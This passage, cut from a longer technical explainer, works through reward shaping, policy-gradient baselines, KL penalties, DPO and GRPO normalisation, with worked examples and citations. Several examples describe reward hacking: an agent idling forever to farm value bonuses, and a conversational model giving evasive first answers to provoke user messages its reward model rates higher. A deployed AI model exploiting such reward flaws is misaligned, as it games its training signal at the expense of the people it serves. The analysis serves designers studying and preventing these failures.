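| γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Qᵢ(s,a) − Vᵢ(s) | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| Qᵢ(s,a) | 5 | 7 | 36 |
| Vᵢ(s′) | 5 | 3 | 40 |

Staying for a while and then leaving always earns something between staying forever and leaving by that door at once, so comparing these three policies is enough to find the best one.

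Adding the **difference in value**, γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), is potential-based shaping with Vᵢ as the potential. All three returns fall by 4, so the front door is still best, even though Vᵢ comes from a reward that favours the side door.

Some current training methods for language models use a term of this kind. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the difference between two states' estimated values, which without discounting is exactly a shaping reward. The paper presents the 1999 theorem as an argument for the form of this reward, not as a guarantee for the whole method. This is because the training algorithm normalises rewards across a group of runs instead of adding exact amounts at each step, and because the value estimates are approximate. The second reason is less serious, since the theorem holds for inaccurate potentials too.

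**The advantage.** Adding λ times the advantage of Rᵢ, for some weight λ, does change the best policy. By definition

Aᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Vᵢ(s) = E[ Rᵢ(s,a,S′) + γVᵢ(S′) − Vᵢ(s) ]

So the advantage Aᵢ is Rᵢ shaped with the potential Vᵢ and then averaged over the next state. Averaging is a redistribution, so neither it nor the shaping affects the ranking, and R + λAᵢ ranks all policies exactly as R + λRᵢ does. In the table, each return is 4 lower with the advantage added than with Rᵢ added. Either addition makes the side door best once λ reaches 0.5.

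*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same transformation to turn a reward into the advantage function of a chosen policy. If the policy is optimal, the new reward is never positive. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper uses the transformation to put rewards into a standard form before measuring how far apart they are.

Adding Aᵢ gives the agent the same incentive to pursue Rᵢ as adding Rᵢ itself, but the sign of Aᵢ makes this easy to miss. When Vᵢ is the best achievable value, Aᵢ is zero for the best action and negative for all others. In the room, it is −4 for the front door, −0.4 for each step of waiting and 0 for the side door. A designer might describe that as a penalty for spoiling the agent's prospects under Rᵢ and expect the agent to keep the side door available while it gets on with the task, but the agent loses 0.4 for each step it keeps that option open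 without using it.

The equivalence holds only if Vᵢ belongs to one fixed policy and the designer computes it with the discount that the agent uses for the task. Otherwise, the false reward for entering states appears again. If a program estimates the advantage as Rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), errors in Vᵢ cancel as any other potential would. If it instead learns Qᵢ and Vᵢ separately and subtracts Vᵢ from Qᵢ, errors in Qᵢ(s,a) don't cancel, and the agent has an incentive to take whichever actions the program overestimates. The equivalence also doesn't cover penalties that subtract the Q-value of a do-nothing action instead of Vᵢ(s), because that changes the added term by an amount that varies from state to state.

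**The task's own advantage.** If Rᵢ is the task reward R itself, then R + λA ranks policies the same way as R + λR, which equals (1 + λ)R. When λ is above −1, 1 + λ is positive, so the ranking is the same as under R. In the room, the task's own advantages are 0 for the front door, −2 for the side door and −0.5 for staying.

| λ | Front door at once | Side door at once | Stay forever |
|---|---|---|---|
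| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

With λ = 1, the gaps between the policies double. With λ = −1, the added term removes all incentive to do the task, so all policies tie. When λ is below −1, the ranking of the policies reverses.

### A value that nobody subtracts

The last row of the first table adds Vᵢ(s′) alone. The agent now gets 4 for every step that leaves it in the room, so staying forever earns 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. It never takes the side door, even though the room has value under Rᵢ only because the agent could take it, and so it collects neither the task reward nor the auxiliary one. Even a small weight is enough, since adding λVᵢ(s′) makes staying best as soon as λ exceeds 1/8.

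This happens because the added term counts the same reward repeatedly. If an agent follows the policy behind Vᵢ and receives an auxiliary reward r after n moves, the value of the state it reaches on its first move includes r discounted by γⁿ⁻¹. The value on the second move includes r discounted by only γⁿ⁻², because r is now closer, but the agent receives this value one step later, so the contribution is again γⁿ⁻¹r. Each of the n moves adds the same amount, for a total of nγⁿ⁻¹r. With γ = 0.9, the total is zero for a reward the agent takes immediately, r for one it takes after one move, and about 3.9r for one it takes after nine or ten. The added term therefore favours rewards several moves away over immediate ones.

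An agent can do even better by departing from that policy. Vᵢ is a forecast calculated on the assumption that the agent will go on to collect Rᵢ. If the agent waits in the room instead, the forecast is still 4 on the next step, and the agent receives another 4.

Multiplying by the discount doesn't help, because γVᵢ(s′) is the shaping reward γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) plus Vᵢ(s), and the shaping reward doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Adding γVᵢ(s′) is therefore equivalent to rewarding the agent with the value of each state in which it acts. Qᵢ(s,a) has the same problem because it is the advantage plus Vᵢ(s). Adding it is equivalent to adding Rᵢ and the value of the current state on every step. Rᵢ favours the side door, but in the room the value term is much larger, and staying wins by 36 to 7.

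Designers can create the same pressure without computing a value function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by language models and notes that they are not guaranteed to be potential-based. Bonuses on every step can favour longer runs, as in the one-exit room. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best.

### What an invariant penalty cannot do

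A penalty that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged cannot make an optimal agent safer. In the room example, the optimal agent leaves by the front door and knocks over the vase, and it still does so under every policy-invariant penalty, however large.

Suppose the designer uses shaping, with a potential of 1,000 for as long as the vase is intact and the run continues. Leaving by the front door now carries a penalty of 1,000. Leaving by the side door carries the same penalty, because the potential has to be zero when the run ends. Staying carries a penalty of 100 per step, which also adds up to 1,000 after discounting. Because the penalties are equal, the front door is still better than the side door by 2.

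Like any shaping, such a penalty affects only what the agent tries while it learns. An agent that loses 1,000 the first time it tries the front door may then avoid it for a long time, which is useful if vases broken during training are expensive.

Weaker forms of invariance let a penalty do a little more. A penalty that keeps the optimal policies but reorders the others can improve an agent whose training never finds the optimum. A penalty can also break a tie between optimal policies in favour of the safer one without reducing the task reward. Beyond ties, greater safety at the optimum always gives up some task reward, because the new best policy was not optimal for the task. In the room, the loss is 2, and a penalty on the front door has to exceed 2 to have any lasting effect.

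A useful safety term therefore has to change the optimal policy, and the designer has to find out which choices it changes. Rᵢ and its advantage change the choice between the doors, as intended, but Qᵢ and Vᵢ(s′), which come from the same auxiliary reward, change the choice between leaving and staying. The vase survives in all four cases, so a test that counts only broken vases would not distinguish an agent that uses the side door from one that never leaves the room.

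## State-dependent offsets and baselines, from policy gradients to language models

At the end of the last section, adding Vᵢ to the reward kept the agent in the room. Vᵢ(s) is a state-only term, which depends on the current state but not on the action taken there. Adding a state-only term b(s) to the reward of a one-step problem favours no action, because all actions in a state get the same amount. The same is true when a training program subtracts b(s) while estimating a gradient. In a problem with several steps, however, adding b(s) to the reward can give the agent a reason to reach some states and avoid others.

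### Subtracting b(s) in a gradient estimate

Policy-gradient methods do without Q-learning's table of values and adjust the policy directly. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in θ raises the expected return J fastest. A program can estimate it by letting the agent take an action a in state s, observing the return R that follows, and changing θ in proportion to

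(R − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and b(s) is the baseline. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE and proved that the average update follows the gradient for any baseline that does not depend on the action the agent took.

The proof is short. The agent takes action a with probability π(a|s), and ∇log π = ∇π/π, so the baseline's average contribution is

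Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient.

The baseline does affect how much individual updates vary. Suppose the agent in the room with two doors must leave immediately and currently chooses each door half the time. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing the front door. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the front door and −0.5 for the side door.

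| Baseline | Update after front door (return 5) | Update after side door (return 3) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 52.5 | −51.5 | 0.5 | 52 |
| 0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

With a baseline of 0, taking the side door makes the agent more likely to take it again, and the agent improves only because updates toward the front door are larger. With a baseline of 4, every update favours the front door. A baseline of −100 has the same effect as adding 100 to both rewards. Grosse and Ba's *Lecture 20* makes this point with a model that answers questions. Rewards of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right answers pose the same problem as rewards of 10 and 11, but with 10 and 11, the update after a wrong answer makes that answer more likely.

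The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate weights each action's return by the squared length of ∇log π, in addition to the action's probability, so it usually differs from the average return. If the agent picks the front door 90% of the time, this baseline is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, while the average return is 4.8. For language models, *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) simplifies the formula by assuming that each token (a word or part of a word) contributes about equally to the gradient. The baseline then becomes an average reward that gives longer answers more weight.

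### Adding b(s) to the reward

In a one-step problem, adding b(s) to the reward raises every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of b over the starting states.

This can fail when there is a second step. An agent starts in room A, where it can leave for a reward of 5 or move to room B for no reward. Room B has two exits, with rewards of 4 and 3, and the agent must take one of them on its next step. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer adds b(A) = 0 to the reward for any action taken in room A and b(B) = 2 to the reward for any action taken in room B.

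| Policy | Original return | With b(s) added to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave from A | 5 | 5 |
| Go to B, take the better exit | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Go to B, take the worse exit | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

The addition doesn't change the best choice in room B, where the better exit is still better by 1. But in room A it makes going to B the best action, as would any b(B) above about 1.56.

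If a training program instead uses the same b(s) as a baseline, the best policy is still to leave from A. The program subtracts 2 from the return when it evaluates the action in B, but the return it uses to evaluate the earlier move from A to B still includes the full 4 or 3. A reward of 2 in B, by contrast, counts towards every earlier action that led there.

Potential-based shaping would cancel the incentive by penalizing entry to room B. With a potential of −2 in B and zero elsewhere, moving from A to B subtracts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the reward, and leaving B adds 2. The better route through B is then worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.6 again. A state-only reward is one of the two terms in a shaping reward, and it creates an incentive whenever the agent controls how often or how soon it receives that term.

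### Offsets shared by all answers to a prompt

Training a language model to answer separate questions is a one-step problem if we treat the prompt x as the state and the whole answer y as the action. The model doesn't choose the prompts, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

This matters for training on human preferences, because comparisons cannot reveal f(x). Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and fit a reward r that predicts which one they prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

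P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁)))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt x. The paper shows that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences between answers. Under the Bradley-Terry preference model, for example, rewards of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. The paper also shows that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy in the standard training problem, which includes a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

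### The KL penalty changes the optimum

The penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The training problem is to maximise

E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is not a state-only term, because it depends on the answer. It costs more to give an answer that has become much likelier than it was under the reference model.

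The best policy has a closed form:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π⋆, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π⋆). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the right answer. With β = 1, the best policy gives it with probability 0.2e / (0.8 + 0.2e), or about 40%. This rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator of each one and the shared denominator, Z(x), by the same factor.

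Designers want this change in the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the learned reward is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the penalty when a program checks answers against a rule, because such a check stays as accurate when the model changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated updates with right-or-wrong rewards make the success rate converge to a level above the reference model's, even with a KL penalty.

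Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the closed form to train without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over all possible answers. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. DPO can then adjust π directly until the differences in β log(π/π_ref) predict people's choices.

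The prompt's offset cancels only when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If the data contain only one rated answer per prompt, the offset remains. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that the program then has to learn it explicitly.

### When the model influences the next prompt

In a conversation, the model's answer affects what the user writes next, so an offset that was harmless for separate questions can become an incentive. Suppose a reward model rates each of two turns, and training maximises the sum. A complete first answer earns 1, and the user then asks a dry follow-up question. An evasive first answer earns 0, but the user replies with an excited message, and the reward model rates all answers to such messages 2 points higher. If the second answers are otherwise equally good, the evasive first answer leads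 to a total 1 point higher. The excited message corresponds to room B.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt contain no information about those 2 points. They may come from the reward model's random starting weights or from anything else that affects its ratings, and the preference data give no reason to correct them. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt. This removes the offset, but the second turn then rewards beating the typical answer, so the model has an incentive to seek prompts where it can do so by a wide margin. If developers train on one turn at a time, treating the conversation so far as a fixed prompt, the second turn's reward never counts towards the first answer. This removes that incentive, but also any legitimate reason to set up a better second turn.

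DPO has a related difficulty with agents that take many steps, such as a model that shops on a simulated website. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) note in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that Z then depends on the current state. Two runs from the same instruction pass through different states, so their Z terms no longer cancel.

This is true if one applies the single-turn formula at every step. The exact solution of the many-step problem has a different form. If V is the value function of the KL-penalised problem and each action has a predictable result, the best policy satisfies

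β log(π⋆(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right side is the reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential. The discounted sum of the shaping terms over a run telescopes to −V(s₀), which is the same for both runs, so the two runs can again be compared. If the website's responses are random, γV(s′) becomes an average over them, and the difference between its value at the actual next state and that average doesn't cancel.

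Shi and colleagues instead penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state-action pair, which leaves a single constant Z for the whole problem. Since a longer run contains more copies of that constant, they also divide by a discounted measure of the run's length. They call the resulting loss a good approximation rather than an exact result, because an agent whose next state contains everything it has done so far can't always reach the ideal visit frequencies.

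### GRPO's group mean

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 models. For each prompt, the program samples a group of G answers and computes their rewards R₁, …, R_G. It then assigns to every token of answer i the advantage

(Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

with both statistics taken over the group.

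Subtracting the mean is almost exactly a baseline. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which violates Williams's condition, but the violation only changes the step size. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show this by writing bᵢ for the average reward of the other G − 1 answers, which is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on answer i. Then

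Rᵢ − mean = ((G − 1)/G)(Rᵢ − bᵢ)

In a group of eight, subtracting the group mean shrinks every update to 7/8 of its size, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. The subtraction also removes any f(x) added to all the rewards in a group.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update for the prompt is ∇p, so training raises the success rate itself. With the division and a large group, the average update is

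∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result and an exact version for finite groups. They also find that other common choices correspond to other functions of p. For example, sampling answers and imitating only the correct ones approximately maximises log p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give a general recipe for translating between changes to the advantage and changes to the objective.

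Since arcsin √p always rises with p, the division doesn't change what is best for a single prompt. Davis and Recht add that a model expressive enough to answer every prompt correctly has the same optimum either way. The division matters when a limited model can do better on some prompts only by doing worse on others. Suppose training could produce a model that solves each of two problems 60% of the time, or one that always solves the first and solves the second 18% of the time. The first model has the higher average success rate, 60% against 59%, but the second has the higher average of 2 arcsin √p, 2.01 against 1.77, so the division favors the second model.

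Researchers have described this reweighting in apparently opposite ways. Liu and colleagues write that GRPO gives higher weight to very easy or very hard questions. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) states that such questions get vanishing weight. The table reconciles these descriptions for the case where each prompt has its own log-odds parameter.

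| Success rate | Weight on a given rise in p | Average update, no division | Average update, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |

Updates are small under both rules when successes are rare, but the division makes them shrink less. When a prompt's success rate falls from 50% to 1%, the update shrinks by a factor of 25 without the division and by a factor of 5 with it.

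Bay and Yearick estimated this effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the increase was smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because in many groups for these problems the answers are all right or all wrong. Every reward in such a group equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update. They estimated that this would happen to 44% of the groups of eight.

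In the same simulation, the initially hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% after 150 steps with the division and 88% without it. Each problem had its own parameter, so training on one could not affect another, and the gap reflects only a difference in speed. In a real model, improving on one problem may make another worse, so this result does not establish which rule is better there.

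Evidence from language models is mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to how sharply the objective curves for each prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Removing both the division and GRPO's adjustment for answer length raised accuracy from 52.6% to 52.9% in one run and 54.4% in another, a gain no larger than the difference between runs. A test this short on a small model can't show what happens near the end of training.

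The division can change where training settles when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a diversity bonus that leads training to a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, the calculated balance between them was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695.

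### Dividing by the length of the answer

Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its length. Unlike the prompt, the length depends on the model's output. If a quarter of the answers in a group are right, and we leave out the division by the standard deviation, a right answer has an advantage of 0.75. That is 0.0075 per token for a 100-token answer and 0.00075 for a 1,000-token one. A wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25, or −0.0025 per token at 100 tokens and −0.00025 at 1,000. Each token is therefore reinforced more strongly in short right answers and penalized less in long wrong ones.

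Dividing by length also means that the baseline's average contribution to the gradient is no longer zero, because the subtracted term, b(x)/length, depends on the answer. Without a baseline, wrong answers would have an advantage of zero at any length, so the lighter penalty for long wrong answers comes from subtracting the group mean.

Liu and colleagues proposed removing both divisions, and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but their length levelled off under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on test problems. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias caused part of the growth in answer length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The comparison removed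 both divisions together, although only the division by length directly favours long wrong answers. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by length, and found that all five did so in their code.

Later studies disagree about how much this matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that with GRPO's averaging, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. Harder problems could also cause this, since they lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update and their opposite effects on length roughly cancel. It argues that the problem is more serious in GSPO, a variant that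 discards more of the updates from wrong answers, so that answers become shorter and shorter.

### Same average update, different endpoint

Even a valid baseline can influence which policy the agent ends up with. Williams's theorem covers the average update from the current policy, but each actual update is random and determines which actions the agent samples next.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0. They used the natural policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless action appears to earn 0 − (−1) = 1, so each time the agent chooses it, the agent becomes more likely to choose it again and can end up choosing it forever. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs converged to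 the worthless action.

High variance alone doesn't explain this. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one give equally noisy updates. Chung and colleagues compared two such baselines on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline got stuck on the second-best action, while all 15 with the higher one reached the best. They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action in this problem. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best action, despite its higher variance, because every update makes that action more likely, whichever action was chosen.

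They found a similar pattern on a grid of four rooms with goals that gave rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Agents with the lowest baseline stopped exploring early and never reached any goal within the time limit. Those with higher baselines received more reward, though they did not fully converge to the best route.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved that the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1 if the step size is suitable and the baseline is the value of the current policy, which is the usual choice. This baseline works because it makes the updates less aggressive, so the probability of the best action never shrinks to zero. Lower variance can't be the reason, since the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. The proof uses the policy's exact value and a step size that depends on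 the true average rewards, neither of which a real learner knows.

A baseline can change the average gradient if the training samples come from a different policy and the program doesn't correct for the difference. The proof at the start of this section weights each action by π(a|s), and with other weights the sum is generally not zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a case where this caused a problem. The researchers deliberately sampled bad outputs to teach the model to avoid them, and used the average reward of those samples as the baseline. Outputs that were bad but not the worst scored above this average, so training made them more likely, and the model quickly learned to produce them. A higher baseline, such as the average reward of the model's own outputs, helped because nearly all of the bad samples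 then fell below it.

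## Bonuses that are not paid back when the episode ends

Potential-based shaping cancels out because the agent gives back the bonus for entering a state when it leaves that state. But the agent never leaves the state in which an episode ends, so that state's potential stays in the total. If two final states have different potentials, the difference acts as an ordinary reward for reaching the one with the higher potential, and the best policy can change.

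### The term left over at the end

Over a run of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, but remains if it does. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this remaining term depends on the agent's actions, which determine where and when the run stops.

In the room with two doors, the front door gives a reward of 5, the side door gives 3, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the designer's potential is 0 in both the room and the yard outside the front door, and 4 in the street outside the side door.

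| Policy | Original return | With these potentials | With a potential of zero at every ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door at once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Side door at once | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 | 3 |
| Stay forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The side door becomes the best choice when the street's potential exceeds the yard's by more than 2/0.9, or about 2.2. Grześ gives a more extreme example, in which one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, they yield 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward becomes the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99.

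The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last move, but this doesn't work. The sum then stops one step earlier and leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}), the discounted potential of the second-to-last state, which could still differ between the two endings.

With several agents, the leftover term can create a new equilibrium. In the coordination game described earlier, two agents on the risky branch earn 10 each if their actions match and lose 10 each if they don't, while the safe branch is worth 5. Suppose the game ends after two steps without discounting, and the state reached by failing to coordinate keeps a potential of 30. Failing to coordinate is then worth 20, and neither agent can do better by changing only its own action.

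### Time limits

Training programs often stop a run after a fixed number of steps. For shaping, the state at the cutoff also counts as an ending. Suppose the room has a potential of 20 and the program stops every run after ten steps. Leaving by the front door at once earns 5 − 20 = −15. Staying until the cutoff earns 0.9¹⁰ × 20 − 20, or about −13, so the agent does better by waiting in the room. If the program uses a potential of zero at the cutoff, waiting earns −20 and leaving is best again.

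The room can keep its potential of 20 in any run that continues past it. The potential then depends on time as well as state, which Devlin and Kudenko's extension of the theorem allows.

The exception is a program that treats a cutoff as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards the agent would have received afterwards. Under shaping, the correct estimate for the last state is lower by Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. Such a program should keep the ordinary potential at the cutoff, because setting it to zero would introduce the error that a zero potential normally prevents.

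### Making the goal look worth reaching

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the reward for the last move is the task reward minus the potential of the state the agent leaves. Giving high potentials to states near the goal therefore adds a large negative reward to the move that reaches it. The optimal policy doesn't change, but a learner may at first assign a low value to reaching the goal.

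Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this happens for Q-learning. Let every entry in the table start at Q₀, and let the task give r_g for reaching the goal and r for any other move. The first visit to the goal raises the learner's estimate, and the first visit to any other ending lowers it, only if the potential of the state before it satisfies

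r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_g − (1 − γ)Q₀

If the table starts at zero and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, all such potentials must lie between 0 and 1.

They also found that a published method for deep reinforcement learning omits the terminal condition. The method adds the same constant to every reward to deliberately make a neural network's initial value estimates too high or too low. It can change the optimal policy because it lacks the last-step correction that the constant bonus in the one-exit room needed.

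Including the correction can distort early training. If each step gives −1 and γ is 0.99, adding 1 to each ordinary step makes it worth 0 but raises the correct shaping reward for ending the run by 100. Every ending gets this extra 100, including bad ones. Müller and Kudenko warn that the agent may therefore spend its early training ending runs in any way it can or, if the sign is reversed, avoiding every ending.

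### A reward for good reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. If a program checks only the final answer, a clear derivation and a rambling one earn the same reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, add a score for the quality of the reasoning. They had a language model compare pairs of reasoning traces, all of which led to right answers, for how efficient and sound they were, both in overall structure and in single steps. They then used 103,000 of these comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model that gives any trace a score r_t. The reward for a response is

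r = r_v (1 − α + α · sigmoid(r_t))

Here r_v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the sigmoid function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer therefore gets a reward of 0, and a right one gets between 0.8 and 1.

The paper states as a theorem that this reward has the same optimal policies as r_v alone. The argument uses the score to define a potential Φ. Each state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its potential is the score of that text if the answer is right and zero otherwise. Over a response of T tokens, the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The paper sets the score of the bare prompt to zero, so the bonus is γᵀ times the score of the finished response.

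But that is the leftover term, which must be zero for the theorem to apply. If it were zero, the shaping rewards for every response would sum to zero. The models train with GRPO, which here assigns one reward to the whole response, so the thinking reward would disappear.

The formal proof has the same gap. It repeats the state-by-state argument from 1999, subtracting the score from every Q-value. But after the last token, no reward is left to earn under either reward function, so the subtraction is valid there only if the finished response scores zero. The proof also leaves out the condition that the answer be right. With that condition, the potential is not a function of the state, because a partial response doesn't determine whether the final answer will be right.

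A single prompt is enough for a counterexample. Suppose it has two right answers whose scores, after the sigmoid, are 0.95 and 0.2. Under r_v both have a reward of 1, so any mix of the two is optimal. Under the new reward they have rewards of 0.99 and 0.84, so the only optimal policy is to always give the first answer.

Every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the old one, which is the weaker, one-way condition from the first section. This holds because every right answer earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so an optimal policy gives only right answers wherever a right answer is available. Zhang and colleagues probably need only this condition, since they want the model to prefer some right answers to others.

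The one-way guarantee assumes that the model can learn to answer every such prompt correctly. A real model may have to trade accuracy against style. Suppose training could produce either of two policies:

| Policy | Right answers | Score of right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful style | 80% | 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 |
| Rambling style | 90% | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756 |

The new reward favours the less accurate policy, but the gate limits how much accuracy the model can lose this way. With α = 0.2, a policy that is right with probability p earns between 0.8p and p. If the most accurate available policy has accuracy p*, it earns at least 0.8p*, so any policy that earns more must have an accuracy of at least 0.8p*. The loss is therefore at most a fifth of the best achievable accuracy.

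The bound applies to the average reward, which is not exactly what GRPO's updates increase. If all the answers in a group are right and α is 0.2, their rewards are 0.8 plus 0.2 times their thinking scores. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the 0.8, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of 0.2. The thinking score therefore has the same influence on the update in such groups whether α is 0.2 or 0.02. With r_v alone, these groups would contribute nothing to the update.

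Accuracy went up when Zhang and colleagues added the thinking reward. They trained three models with and without it and tested them on five general reasoning benchmarks and five mathematical ones. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | General, r_v only | General, with thinking reward | Mathematics, r_v only | Mathematics, with thinking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
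| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 |

All six averages rose by 2.0 to 3.9 points, with about 11% more computing time on the 7-billion-parameter model. The thinking reward also did 1.0 to 2.4 points better than an existing model that scores reasoning step by step, when both were used in the same formula. Even without training on it, the score helps identify correct responses. When Qwen3-8B wrote 16 responses to each problem of a 2024 mathematics competition and the program kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%.

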